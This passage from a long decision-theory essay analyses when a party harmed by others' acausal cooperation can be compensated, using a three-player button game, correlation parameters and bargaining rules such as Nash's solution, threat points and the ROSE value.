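In the first round, *k* can guarantee −$2 by doing nothing, which eliminates the outcome in which all three press and nobody pays *k*. The second round eliminates the outcome in which nobody cooperates, because *i* and *j* can each guarantee more than $0. By the third round, the full deal is the only remaining outcome in which *k* presses, so *k* can guarantee −$1.50 by pressing. That eliminates the outcome in which *i* and *j* cooperate without *k*, leaving only the full deal.

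*k* does not need to assume that the pair would cooperate without it to reach the deal here. The outcome in which nobody cooperates drops out one round before the outcome in which only the pair cooperate, so *k* can no longer hope to stop them by refusing.

However, this result depends on how ties between payoffs are broken. Fourny's method assumes that no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes, and the button game contains many ties. He suggests removing them by adjusting the payoffs very slightly, but some adjustments change the answer. Suppose that *k* did a fraction of a cent better when it pressed with one of the pair than when the pair pressed without it, and that the one who pressed with *k* also did slightly better than if nobody pressed. The second round would then eliminate the pair's separate deal, and the third would eliminate every other outcome, leaving no equilibrium.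 The calculation also takes the payment of 75 cents as given, so it doesn't explain why the pair should offer that amount.

Agents in ECL also cannot expect anything close to perfect prediction. The elimination works because each player can rely on the others to have followed every step and foreseen her choice, but *k* has only a rough idea of how *i* and *j* reason.

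## Judging whether the harmed party may believe it

Finnveden left open whether *k* may reasonably believe that by refusing it would lose the payment but not stop *i* and *j* from pressing. The answer depends on how the three agents reason. *k* doesn't have to be certain, so it helps to work out how confident it has to be.

### How much *k* has to believe

Three numbers determine whether any payment suits both sides:

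- *q* is how much more likely *k* thinks the pair are to pay if *k* helps.
- *c* is how much more likely the pair think *k* is to help if they pay.
- *d* is how much more likely *k* thinks the pair are to press their own buttons if *k* helps.

Let *t* be the total payment in dollars, with *i* and *j* each sending half. Helping costs *k* $1, raises its expected payment by *qt* dollars, and raises its expected loss from the pair's buttons by 2*d* dollars. So *k* gains by helping if *qt* > 1 + 2*d*, which means the total payment must be more than (1 + 2*d*)/*q* dollars.

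Paying costs *i* and *j* *t*/2 dollars each. *k*'s help is worth $1 to each of them, and paying makes it more likely by *c*, so they gain if the total payment is less than 2*c*. Some payment satisfies both sides exactly when *k*'s minimum is below the pair's maximum, which rearranges to:

*c* × *q* > 1/2 + *d*

If *d* is zero, this is the condition for a two-party deal, with the pair counting as one party. *k*'s help is worth twice what it costs and money is worth its face value, so the product of the two influences has to be more than 1/2. Any influence *k* has over the pair's own deal raises this threshold.

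The condition gives the same verdicts as the three baselines:

| Baseline | *c* | *q* | *d* | *c* × *q* | 1/2 + *d* | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Others-unchanged | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Pair-continues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The all-refuse baseline still fails when influence is weaker, because under it *d* always equals *q*, and *c* × *q* can't be more than 1/2 + *q* when *c* is at most 1. The two joint beliefs that led *k* to opposite choices in the discussion of dependency equilibria also differ in just this number, *d*, which is close to 0 under one and close to 1 under the other.

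Suppose *c* and *q* are both 0.8. Their product is 0.64, so a deal is possible as long as *d* is below 0.14. If *d* is zero, any total payment between $1.25 and $1.60 works. If *d* is 0.1, *k* needs more than $1.50, and if *d* is 0.14, no payment works.

This requires a lot of *k*. If *q* is 0.8, *k* must think the pair are at least 80% likely to pay if *k* helps. Assuming they never pay without pressing, *k* must also think they are at least 80% likely to press if *k* helps. With *d* below 0.14, *k* must therefore think they are more than 66% likely to press even if *k* refuses. The influences must also be strong. If *c* and *q* are equal, each must be above about 0.71, even when *d* is zero.

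The condition is easier to meet when the pair do less harm. If each of their buttons took only 25 cents from *k*, the condition would be *c* × *q* > 1/2 + *d*/4, and with influences of 0.8 a deal would be possible for *d* below 0.56.

### Refusing for a reason the pair don't have

The best argument for a small *d* comes from a principle that Oesterheld states for correlated decisions in general. If an agent acts only for a certain reason, it learns nothing from its act about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Suppose Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. Her reason is to stop the bleeding, so someone who saw this would expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to bandage his left arm. They wouldn't expect him to bandage his right arm, or people in general to start bandaging things.

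Suppose *k* refuses because it would be better off if *i* and *j* didn't cooperate. *i* and *j* don't share that reason, since their deal brings them $2 each, so *k*'s refusal is no evidence that they won't press their buttons. All three might even be following the same policy, under which each cooperates acausally if more acausal cooperation would be good for its own values, and refuses otherwise. *k* would then refuse while *i* and *j* cooperated, so *k* would still suffer the harm and would also have given up the payment.

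Oesterheld's example of Dennis shows what goes wrong if *k* hopes for more. Dennis is playing a donation game with people who reason as he does, and he would be best off if everyone except him cooperated. He can't achieve this by deciding that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" and expecting the others to reach the same conclusion, because they have no reason to make an exception for Dennis. If anything, his reasoning is evidence that another player, Dana, will make an exception for herself. *k* would be making the same mistake if it expected *i* and *j* to adopt a rule against cooperating in ways that hurt *k*.

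Dana complicates this. *k* might refuse because it hopes to keep its dollar and receive the payment anyway. *i* and *j* are each similarly tempted to keep their own dollar and hope that the other presses. If *k* refuses for this reason, that is evidence that the deal between *i* and *j* will fail, which *k* would welcome. But *k* can't exploit this, because if it refused in order to get that evidence, its real reason would be to stop the pair, and *i* and *j* don't share that reason.

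### Refusing out of general doubt

*k* might instead refuse because it doubts that acausal influence is a reason to do anything. *i* and *j* could easily have the same doubt, and their own deal depends on acausal influence as much as any deal with *k* does. If *k* comes to doubt this after thinking it through, it should expect *i* and *j* to press less often, and *d* may be large.

A *k* that rejects acausal reasoning outright won't treat this as a reason for refusing, because it doesn't count evidence of that kind. A *k* that is unsure is a harder case. Suppose it thinks that, if it refuses, general doubt will be the cause with probability *s*, and that such doubt would make the pair 80 percentage points less likely to press. If its other reasons for refusing are no evidence about the pair, *d* is 0.8*s*. With *c* and *q* at 0.8, a deal is possible only if *s* is below 17.5%. For an agent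 that takes ECL seriously but is far from convinced, *s* could well be higher.

*k* may not have to average over its possible motives, because it can notice which one it has. Evidential decision theorists make a similar point about the smoking case with the *tickle defence*, which *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* summarises. A smoker feels an urge to smoke before she decides, and once she has noticed it, smoking gives her no further evidence about her health. Likewise, if *k* notices its own doubt, it can lower its estimate of the pair's cooperation straight away. Refusing then adds little evidence, so *d* stays small.

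However, the defence could also remove the influence *k* needs. If *k* notices that it is inclined to make deals, it can, before acting, raise its estimate that the pair will keep their side of the deal. Helping may then add little to that estimate.

### Does the same principle rule out the payment?

*i* and *j* don't have *k*'s reason for helping either, because *k* would help for the payment and nobody is offering to pay *i* or *j*. On a narrow reading, Oesterheld's principle therefore makes *q* zero as well as *d*, and *k* should refuse.

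Describing the reason more abstractly avoids this. *k* helps because doing its part is evidence that the others will do theirs, which would benefit *k*, and *i* and *j* have the same reason to do their parts. But this choice of description looks suspicious, because a sufficiently abstract description could make any two decisions match.

Finnveden, discussing why agents might avoid information, proposes a test that leaves less room for choosing a convenient description. Alice should treat her choice as evidence about Bob's only insofar as Bob has an analogous reason, meaning that he too is trying to influence somebody to act in a way that is better for him. The chain of influence must eventually lead back to Alice.

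The payment passes this test because *k* helps in order to influence the pair, and the pair pays in order to influence *k*. A refusal intended to stop the pair fails it. For *i* to have an analogous reason to leave its button alone, doing so would have to influence somebody in a way that benefits *i*. But the agent it would influence is *j*, and *i* would lose $3 if *j* also left its button alone. So *q* can be large while *d* is small. Finnveden offers the test as a judgement rather than a theorem, and it shows only that *q* and *d* can differ. Both *q* and *c* could still be too small for a deal.

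DiGiovanni gives one reason to expect this, arguing that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values. Whatever makes two agents reason alike, such as a common origin, has probably also shaped what they want. A weaker link to the pair doesn't help *k* if it reduces *c* and *q* as well as *d*. If *c* and *q* are 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, a deal is just possible. If all three are halved, *c* × *q* is 0.16, but a deal would require it to be more than 0.55.

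Oesterheld doubts that agents correlate only with close copies of themselves. Decision theories, as people currently conceive of them, are compatible with very many kinds of mind, and two evidential decision theorists can want entirely different things. But agents with different values who share a theory may still use it differently, because it leaves open how they assign the conditional probabilities on which *c* and *q* depend.

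The size of the universe doesn't settle the question either. In Oesterheld's example, making each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate produces 10 million more cooperators, even if 99.99% of all agents don't correlate with us. But in a larger universe, *k* also has more total influence over harmed parties like itself, and they give up more in total by helping.

Suppose that the button game is being played in very many places. Let *R* be *k*'s influence over other harmed parties and *S* the pair's influence over other pairs, while *c*, *q* and *d* now describe influence across all the games. *k* then gains if *qt* > *R* + 2*d*, and the pair gain if 2*c* > *St*. A payment that suits both exists if:

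(*c* × *q*)/(*R* × *S*) > 1/2 + *d*/*R*

Even with *d* at zero and both sides equally placed, each side's influence over the other must be at least 71% of its influence over its own kind. Finnveden's rough minimum of 10% for people with different values would be far too low.

### The influence an agent can use

An agent can't use some of its acausal influence. If someone gives to charity out of kindness, that may be evidence that similar people do too. But she can't use this by giving *because* it is evidence, since she would then be acting on reasoning that the others may never have gone through. In deals, she can use only her influence over people who also think about acausal influence.

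This reduces *q* for *k*. Suppose *k* has 90 points of influence over pairs that would decide on the payment by acausal reasoning, and none over the rest. If 60% of pairs would decide that way, *q* is 0.54, and *c* would have to be above about 0.93. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also raises the possibility that agents form separate clusters, each with its own way of making decisions, and have influence only within their own cluster.

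The same limit can make *d* smaller. If *i* and *j* press out of habit or affection for each other, *k* can't affect that by reasoning about acausal influence. *k* then has no reason to hope that refusing would stop them, but it might still influence a payment they decide on in another way.

Nguyen and Aldred are more optimistic about cooperation between agents who differ. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* proposes that agents first make an abstract commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. The idea would occur to many agents, and their different circumstances would matter less because they would all be deciding whether to make the same commitment. But a harmed party that already knows it stands to lose is the least likely to be in a similar position.

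A commenter on the post objects that intending to do something isn't the same as making one's future self do it. Later deciding to carry out the commitment is evidence about others who face a similar concrete choice, but perhaps not about whether anyone made the commitment in the first place. *k*'s decision to press might then be evidence mostly about other harmed parties deciding whether to press their own buttons.

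### Could the influence be negative?

*k* would be even worse off if its influence over the payment were negative, so that helping made the pair less likely to pay. Oesterheld finds negative correlations implausible. If you think that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and you learn that a randomly chosen one does, you would probably raise your estimate slightly. If that agent correlated negatively with the rest, you would have to lower it. A few eccentric agents may reason as others do and then do the opposite, but he doubts evolution would produce many of them.

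An agent could try to become negatively correlated on purpose, hoping to defect while everyone else cooperates. Oesterheld answers that it would then have to cooperate whenever the others defected. An agent that starts with no correlation could defect without making this change. If an agent starts with a positive correlation, making the change would be evidence that others were making it too, and so that there would be more defection. *k* therefore can't stop the pair by making itself negatively correlated.

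It is also mathematically impossible for every pair in a group of three or more to be opposed. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld measures this with *covariance*, which describes how far two quantities vary together. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, an agent who is equally likely to do either has a covariance with another agent equal to a quarter of her influence over it, or 1/4 when that influence is complete.

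The lower limit follows from the fact that a variance can't be negative. The variance of the total number of cooperators among *n* agents is the sum of their *n* individual variances, each at most 1/4, plus the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. If the total is to stay at or above zero, the average covariance can't be below:

−1/(4(*n* − 1))

The average covariance can be as high as 1/4 however many agents there are, but among a million agents it can't be lower than about −0.00000025. An average agent's covariances with all the others then add up to at least −1/4, but they could add up to almost 250,000. Oesterheld cautiously argues from this that agents who are unsure should act as though positive correlations dominate, since they have little influence to lose if they are wrong. He adds that the argument may depend on how likely one thinks the various covariances are.

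*k* has less reason than most agents to be reassured by the argument. With only three agents, the average can be as low as −1/8. Also, the limit applies to averages, and Oesterheld excludes agents who, like a harmed party, have reason to think they are unusual.

A negative *d* would help *k*. If *c* and *q* were both 0.7, their product would be 0.49, slightly too small for a deal when *d* is zero. A *d* of −0.05 would make a deal possible. *d* might be negative if the reflection that leads *k* to help sometimes makes *i* and *j* worry about harming *k*, so that they don't press their buttons.

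### Estimates that nobody can check

To estimate *d*, *k* compares two probabilities: that the pair will press if *k* helps, and that they will press if *k* refuses. Since *k* will either help or refuse, events can test at most one of them. Observed frequencies can't supply the other. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision every time, the record would show no correlation, because neither decision varied. He thinks talk of correlated decisions makes sense only as a claim about degrees of belief.

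Two agents could therefore agree on everything they can test and still disagree about *d*. Suppose *i* and *j* assume that *k* will put *d* at 0.05 and help, but *k* puts it at 0.3 and refuses. A deal that all three wanted then fails. *k* never finds out what would have happened if it had helped, and nothing later will show any of them that they were wrong. Finnveden adds that if influence is only a matter of credences, it isn't clear why two agents' estimates of their influence over each other should match. The agents may rely on different intuitions.

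These estimates aren't arbitrary, however. *k* doesn't know which option it will take, so it has to think about both in the same way, and events do test its prediction for the option it takes. Its general methods also produce many other predictions that it can check. Competent agents might therefore converge on similar methods, but they might not, because methods that predict actual events equally well can still differ about events that never occur. Occasionally trying the option it thinks is worse would teach *k* nothing, since it can't see what a distant pair do.

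People who disagree about *d* but have to decide together can compare the methods behind their estimates. Suppose *k* is a civilisation with two advisers, who put *d* at 0.05 and 0.3. The average is 0.175, which is too high for a deal if *c* and *q* are both 0.8. But the advisers could test their methods on questions whose answers can be checked, such as what an unfamiliar reasoner will do in a puzzle. If the first adviser's method did well enough to earn three times the weight of the other, the estimate would fall to about 0.11 and a deal would be possible. They could also combine their methods before making any estimate, which takes more work but lets each adviser correct the other. Either way, they are assuming that a method that works on checkable questions will work on this one.

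### When *k* should look for more evidence

Finnveden asks when evidential decision theorists should pay to learn more about their influence. In one of his cases, Alice and Bob play their symmetric game again, where each can pay $1 to give the other $3, but their influence over each other is either 50 or 10 percentage points. Each expects to gain 50 cents by paying the $1 if the influence is high, and to lose 70 cents if it is low. If the two are equally likely, paying without finding out loses each of them 10 cents on average. Finding out first, and paying the $1 only if the influence is high, gains each of them an average of 25 cents minus the cost of finding out. Finnveden concludes that agents in symmetric positions will always buy such evidence if it is cheap enough and could change their decision.

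The same policy can backfire in the button game, which isn't symmetric. Suppose that *c* and *q* are 0.8, the total payment is $1.50, and *d* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. If *k* helps without investigating, it expects to lose 20 cents. If it learns *d* first and helps only when *d* is zero, it expects to gain 10 cents, so the information seems to be worth up to that much. But *k* would then help in only half the cases, and the average influence of *i* and *j* over its help would fall to 0.4. They would pay no more than 80 cents in total, but *k* needs at least $1.25. Investigating makes the deal work only if *i* and *j* can also learn *d* and pay only when it is zero.

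Finnveden finds a similar trap in the circle where Alice has influence over Bob, Bob over Carol, and Carol over Alice, with the same $1 and $3 at stake. Now suppose that each influence is equally likely to be complete or absent, and that finding out about any one of them costs 10 cents. Alice has three policies to compare:

| Alice pays Carol | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Without investigating | $0.50 |
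| Only if Alice has influence over Bob | $0.15 |
| Only if Carol has influence over Alice | $0.90 |

If Alice checks her influence over Bob, she saves half her payments. But Bob, reasoning the same way, checks his influence over Carol and pays Alice only half as often. If Alice instead checks Carol's influence over her, Bob checks Alice's influence over him, and he withholds his money only when her choice made no difference to his. Finnveden infers that agents should investigate who can influence them rather than whom they can influence, though he still finds this conclusion puzzling. By this rule, *k* should investigate *c*, and *i* and *j* should investigate *q*.

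*i* and *j* also have to avoid taking their own decision as given when they estimate *k*'s influence over it, because they would then always find that *k* has none. Finnveden suggests using only evidence whose probability doesn't depend on the choice whose influence is being estimated. Such evidence can raise or lower the estimate but leaves it the same on average. For example, if *q* is 0.8, *k* might be equally likely to learn that it is really 1 or 0.6, but *k* can't expect every possible result to lower *q*.

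Party *k* can safely find out which decision theory *i* and *j* use and whether they think about acausal influence at all. A leak about what they have actually decided isn't evidence of this kind, because *k*'s own choice is evidence about their decision, and it would reduce *q* to zero.

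## Setting compensation without rewarding threats

Suppose *k* is convinced that *i* and *j* will press whatever *k* does, and that they will pay if *k* helps. With full influence, any total payment between $1 and $2 leaves all three better off than if *i* and *j* cooperated without *k*. The examples so far have mostly used $1.50. The players can't negotiate the amount, so they need a rule that each would arrive at separately.

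### Dividing the extra dollar

The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, is one such rule. In Alice and Bob's asymmetric game, if Bob sends *t* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *t*. The product is zero at $2, where Alice gains nothing, and at $2.50, where Bob gains nothing. It is highest halfway between, at $2.25.

Finnveden chose about $2.33 for this game because it gives Alice and Bob the same expected gain. That choice requires comparing Alice's gains with Bob's, but the Nash solution doesn't. Doubling the scale on which Alice measures her welfare would double the product at every value of *t*, so the product would still be highest at $2.25. This makes the Nash solution useful for civilisations whose values have no common unit.

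Treutlein thinks that agents in ECL might converge on the Nash solution because it follows from a few plausible requirements. The outcome should be Pareto-optimal, and it shouldn't depend on the units used to measure each player's utility or on how we label the players. If some players kept their payoffs and the rest bargained again over what was left, the rest should reach the same result as before. An agent who looks for reasonable requirements and finds these can hope that others will find them too. Treutlein offers this only as an informal judgement about psychology.

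Oesterheld had suggested a different rule, which rescales everyone's utilities so that they vary equally and then maximises their sum. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no compromise. In one of his two-player games, the rule makes player 2 three units better off and player 1 one unit worse off, so player 1 would refuse. The Nash solution never leaves anyone below the disagreement point, but its result depends heavily on where that point is.

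In the button game, players can transfer money freely, so the Nash solution gives each bargainer its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of what the deal adds. If the disagreement point is that nobody cooperates, everyone gets $1, and *i* and *j* do better by leaving. If the disagreement point is that *i* and *j* cooperate without *k*, the disagreement payoffs of *i*, *j* and *k* are (2, 2, −2), for a total of $2. All three can make $3 together, so the deal adds $1 for them to share.

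Splitting the gain into three equal shares leaves *i* and *j* with about $2.33 each and *k* with about −$1.67. This requires a total payment to *k* of about $1.33. If *i* and *j* count as one bargainer, they get 50 cents between them and *k* gets the other 50 cents. *k* then ends up with −$1.50, and the payment is $1.50, as before.

One reason to divide the gain into three shares is that all three parties are needed to create it. Pressing costs *k* $1 and is worth only $1 to *i*, so *i* and *k* would have nothing to share if *j* refused to pay. But *i* and *j* reason so similarly that neither is likely to refuse while the other pays, which is a reason to count them as one party and divide the gain into two shares.

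The same two rules work when influence is partial. The Nash solution sets the payment a third of the way from the least *k* will accept to the most the pair will pay if there are three bargainers, and halfway if there are two. If *k* and the pair each have 80 points of influence over whether the other does its part, and *k* has none over the pair's own deal, the range runs from $1.25 to $1.60. The payment is then about $1.37 with three bargainers and $1.43 with two.

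### Treutlein's replacement for the disagreement point

Treutlein proposes a way to calculate the disagreement point without naming a pair in advance. For each player, it assumes the same worst case as his theorem about the core, in which every other player does its part in whichever group's Pareto-optimal compromise is worst for that player. The player's disagreement payoff is the most it could get on its own in that case. Treutlein's examples show that this point doesn't always lead to a stable bargaining solution, although he says it does.

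In his game with a harmed third player, players 1 and 2 can each get 5 by pursuing their own goals without help. Player 3 gets 5 from its own efforts and nothing from the others if they compromise only with each other. The disagreement point is therefore (5, 5, 5).

To find the Nash solution, suppose that players 1 and 2 each put a share *s* of their effort into the compromise with everyone, which yields (6, 6, 17), and the rest into the compromise between the two of them, which yields (8, 8, 5). (Pursuing their own goals would only lower the product.) They each get 8 − 2*s*, and player 3 gets 5 + 12*s*. The product of the three gains is

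(3 − 2*s*) × (3 − 2*s*) × 12*s*

This is highest when *s* is one half, so the Nash solution is (7, 7, 11). But players 1 and 2 can still secure 8 each by leaving player 3 out, so the solution is unstable.

The replacement point doesn't help in Treutlein's other three-player game either, where player 3 contributes little and nobody is harmed. In that game it equals the payoffs when nobody cooperates, so players 1 and 2 would still do better by leaving player 3 out. In the button game, the replacement point is (0, 0, −2), because *i* acting alone can count on nothing from *j*. The Nash solution then gives *i* and *j* about $1.67 each and *k* about −$0.33, so *i* and *j* would leave to get $2 each.

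Treutlein's theorem guarantees that a stable outcome exists, but not that the Nash solution from this disagreement point is stable. The disagreement point reflects what each player could get alone, so it accounts for the harm that *i* and *j* might do to *k*, but not for the $4 that *i* and *j* could make together.

Treutlein also observes that the Nash solution is always stable if the disagreement point is in the core. Everyone gets at least as much in the solution as at the disagreement point, so any group that could improve on the solution could also improve on the disagreement point. Since the solution is Pareto-optimal, we only need to check that no group smaller than the whole can improve on the disagreement point. The point (2, 2, −2) meets this condition, so *k* gets a stable deal at either −$1.67 or −$1.50. In the game with the harmed third player, the corresponding point is (8,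 8, 5). No outcome improves on it for everyone, because player 3 has nothing to offer the other two.

One can instead keep the individual disagreement payoffs as the baseline for measuring gains and rule out any outcome that a group would reject in favor of what it could get by itself. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive this method from a set of axioms in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*. They use "threat" for anything a group could get by itself, whether or not it hurts anyone.

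Their model assumes that nobody does worse alone than when no group has formed, but *k* does. Suppose we nevertheless start from (0, 0, −2) and require that *i* and *j* get at least $4 between them. They then get exactly $2 each and *k* gets −$1, so the whole of the extra dollar goes to *k*. This outcome is stable, but it gives *i* and *j* no reason to include *k*. Unless they had full influence over *k*, they would expect to lose by paying.

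### How harmful options can pay

Setting *k*'s disagreement payoff at a loss makes a deal possible, but it can also reward the others for being able to hurt *k*. If the other two bargain as one party, each dollar they take off *k*'s disagreement payoff moves 50 cents from *k* to them in the final deal.

Suppose again that *i* has a second button that costs it $1, takes $5 from *k* and helps nobody. If *k* assumes that *i* would press it without a deal, the disagreement payoffs are $3 for the pair and −$7 for *k*. The Nash solution now gives the pair $6.50 and *k* −$3.50. The pair gains $2 at *k*'s expense because *i* has the second button, even though *i* never presses it.

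To avoid this, *k* can ask what *i* and *j* would do if *k* couldn't respond. Harm they would do anyway is a *side effect*, and harm they would do only to influence *k* is a *threat*. *i* and *j* each gain $2 from pressing their ordinary buttons, so that harm is a side effect and belongs in the baseline. *i* would have no reason to press the second button if *k* couldn't respond, so that harm is a threat and *k* should leave it out.

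*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a similar button. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's money. She says she will do so unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob could not respond, she would not spend the $500, so this is purely a threat. Suppose they nevertheless bargained from the payoffs if she carried it out, which are $9,500 for her and nothing for him. Under the Nash solution, he would then pay her $4,750.

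The test is less clear when *i* and *j* don't care how much harm they do. Suppose *i* could replace its ordinary button with one that takes $5 from *k* instead of $1 but is otherwise the same, so that both versions are equally good for the pair. Treutlein's replacement point is the worst compromise for *k* among those that are Pareto-optimal for the pair, so it includes the more harmful button and puts *k* at −$6. A rule meant to exclude threats would then include one that costs nothing to carry out. To prevent this, the baseline could have the pair choose the less harmful option whenever they are indifferent.

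### Paying the pair to stop

The choice of baseline matters even more when the group would be better off if the pair stopped. Suppose each of their buttons takes $4 from *k*. By pressing both, the pair gain $4 and *k* loses $8. The group now does best if only *k* presses, for a total of $1. If *k* has enough money, it could pay *i* and *j* to leave their buttons alone.

With the pair as one bargainer, the Nash solution gives:

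| Baseline | The pair | *k* | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | $0.50 | $0.50 | the pair send *k* $1.50 |
| The pair press without *k* | $6.50 | −$5.50 | *k* sends the pair $4.50 |

In both rows, *i* and *j* don't press and *k* does. The baseline determines whether *k* has to pay for protection from the harm or gets it for free, which is worth $6 to *k*. By the test above, *k* has to pay, because *i* and *j* would press even if *k* could not respond. They would also reject the first deal, since they can make $4 without *k*.

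*k*'s payment must also be evidence that the pair will stop. Leaving aside *k*'s own button, suppose *k* pays *t* dollars. Let *r* be *k*'s influence over whether the pair stop, and let *c* be the pair's influence over whether *k* pays. *k* gains if 8*r* is more than *t*, and the pair gain if *ct* is more than 4, so some payment benefits both sides if *c* × *r* is more than one half. *k* may have this influence even if merely refusing to help would not stop the pair. The pair would stop in order to be paid, and *k* would pay in order to make them stop, so their reasons are analogous.

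If parties like *k* regularly pay for protection, others may acquire harmful buttons to get the payments. *k* therefore has to apply the test to the earlier choices of *i* and *j* as well as their present ones. If *i* and *j* could have built equally useful buttons that did no harm, but chose the harmful ones because *k* would pay them to stop, the harm is a threat. *k* should then start from what they would have built if *k* had been unable to respond.

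### Nash's threat point

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends John Nash's bargaining solution by letting threats determine the disagreement point. Each player first chooses a threat, which is what she will do if they reach no agreement. The *threat point* is the pair of payoffs that results when neither player could improve her final bargain by choosing a different threat.

Treutlein gives a two-player example based on a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 4 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Player 2 has a third option, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 and player 1 a payoff of −3 or −4. With mutual defection as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is for both players to cooperate and get 4 each.

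But player 2 does better by threatening to use the third option. Player 1's best reply is to threaten to defect, which makes the threat point (−3, 2). The product of the players' gains over that point is largest when player 1 gains 5.5 and player 2 gains 2.75, so their payoffs are 2.5 and 4.75. Player 1 ends up with less than the 3 it would have got if both had defected.

If the pair bargains as one party in the original button game, the threat point is the same as the pair-continues baseline. Pressing brings the pair money and hurts *k*, so it is both their best action and their best threat. Once *i* has the second button, the threat point differs from the baseline because the pair would threaten to use that button, which would give *k* the −$3.50 calculated above.

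Dependency equilibria don't rule out such outcomes. Treutlein proves that the Nash solution measured from the threat point is always a dependency equilibrium. If a player could get more than the bargain gives her by choosing freely while the others carried out their threats, she would have improved her bargain by choosing a different threat. So some joint belief always supports giving in to threats.

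Treutlein nevertheless doubts that threats should count in ECL. To make a threat, people must commit to doing something they wouldn't otherwise want to do, and they often can't make such commitments credible. He also thinks that rational agents should refuse to be coerced, so they shouldn't measure their gains against what would happen if the other side carried out a threat. He expects threats to matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, because nobody in ECL makes explicit threats. But he isn't certain, because nobody in ECL explicitly bargains either, yet bargaining theory may still apply.

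Later work on Nash's solution supports the same conclusion. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give it a firmer foundation and extend it to two players who can make contracts and meet repeatedly. They find that threats are much easier to enforce there than in Nash's one-off game. But ECL offers neither contracts nor repeated meetings. If *k* refused, *i* would not find out, and pressing the second button would cost *i* a dollar and gain it nothing.

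### Extortion and ordinary trade

Refusing to give in to threats is only useful if *k* can tell them from offers. Armstrong (2016), in *extortion and trade negotiations*, points out that in ordinary trade, too, each side implicitly threatens to walk away. He calls a demand extortion if it meets all of these conditions:

- The extorter does best if the victim gives in.
- The victim is worse off giving in than under the default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat.
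- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than not carrying it out, and also worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The pair's ordinary buttons don't meet the third condition, because pressing them is profitable, even when each button takes $4 from *k*. So *i* and *j* would not be extorting *k* by asking for money to stop. Demanding money to leave the second button alone would meet all four conditions, if the default is that *i* doesn't press it.

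Armstrong mainly argues that people disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed the default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed it was that a country could station missiles in an allied state, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Similarly, *i* and *j* may assume that they can press, while *k* assumes that nobody will harm it.

Intentions don't always determine whether something is blackmail. A photographer who sells a couple pictures of their affair is a blackmailer, but perhaps not if the couple happened to be in the background of another shot. Armstrong then imagines photographers who never set out to catch couples, but who stay in business only if they happen to work where affairs are common. Harmful buttons could likewise become common because they attract payments, even if nobody built one for that purpose.

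Armstrong thinks having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know it. Distant agents can't announce a default to one another, so they need one that each can work out alone. A reasonable candidate is what the pair would do if *k* could not respond, since all three can calculate it from the payoffs.

### The ROSE value

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, criticises solutions under which players profit from inventing ways to hurt each other. Under one such solution, if a player gains an option that she doesn't care about but that her opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor would take a fallback seriously only if it were the other side's best response once negotiations had failed, since otherwise that side would regret choosing it.

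The pair's ordinary buttons pass this test if *i* and *j* act as one player. If they act separately, neither gains by pressing its own button, so in the fallback nobody presses and *k* returns to the all-refuse baseline. Diffractor acknowledges that with more than two players, it is unclear whether those outside a group would work together. A commenter suggests using what actually happens when bargaining fails, but adds that nobody observes the outcome of a conflict the players avoid.

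Treutlein recommends studying a later proposal of Diffractor's, the ROSE value (for *random-order surplus extraction*). With two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One side moves first. It chooses an action and pays the other side just enough to respond in the way that is best for the two of them in total.
2. The second side promises the first the amount it would get this way. In return, the first side agrees to whatever is best overall, and the second keeps the rest.
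3. The final payoffs are the average over the two possible orders.

Suppose the pair are one player and move first. They press, and *k*'s best response would be to do nothing and get −$2. They therefore pay *k* $1 to press its button, which covers its cost and leaves it at −$2, and they keep $5. If *k* moves first, the most it can get is still −$2, by leaving its button alone. The pair promise it that amount, have it press, and again keep $5.

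The ROSE value therefore gives the entire extra dollar to *i* and *j*. With full influence, *k* breaks even by helping, but with any less it would expect to lose. Persuading an uncertain *k* requires a higher payment.

When each of the pair's buttons takes $4 from *k*, the ROSE value is kinder to *k*. *k* pays the pair the $4 they give up by stopping, they pay *k* $1 for pressing its own button, and *k* ends up with −$4. Each side only covers the other's cost, so *k* keeps the whole gain from stopping the harm, and the pair keep the whole gain from *k*'s help. With the pair as one player in every case, *k* gets:

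| | Nash solution, pair-continues baseline | Nash solution, threat point | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −$1.50 | −$1.50 | −$2 |
| *i* also has the $5 button | −$1.50 | −$3.50 | −$2 |
| The pair's buttons each take $4 from *k* | −$5.50 | −$5.50 | −$4 |

The second button doesn't change the ROSE value, because pressing it would hurt *k* equally whether or not *k* helped. Pressing it would take $5 from what *k* could get by refusing, but $6 from what the group could make in total, because it also costs *i* $1. The pair would then have $1 less to extract. A more harmful version of *i*'s ordinary button would reduce both amounts equally, so *i* would gain nothing by switching to it.

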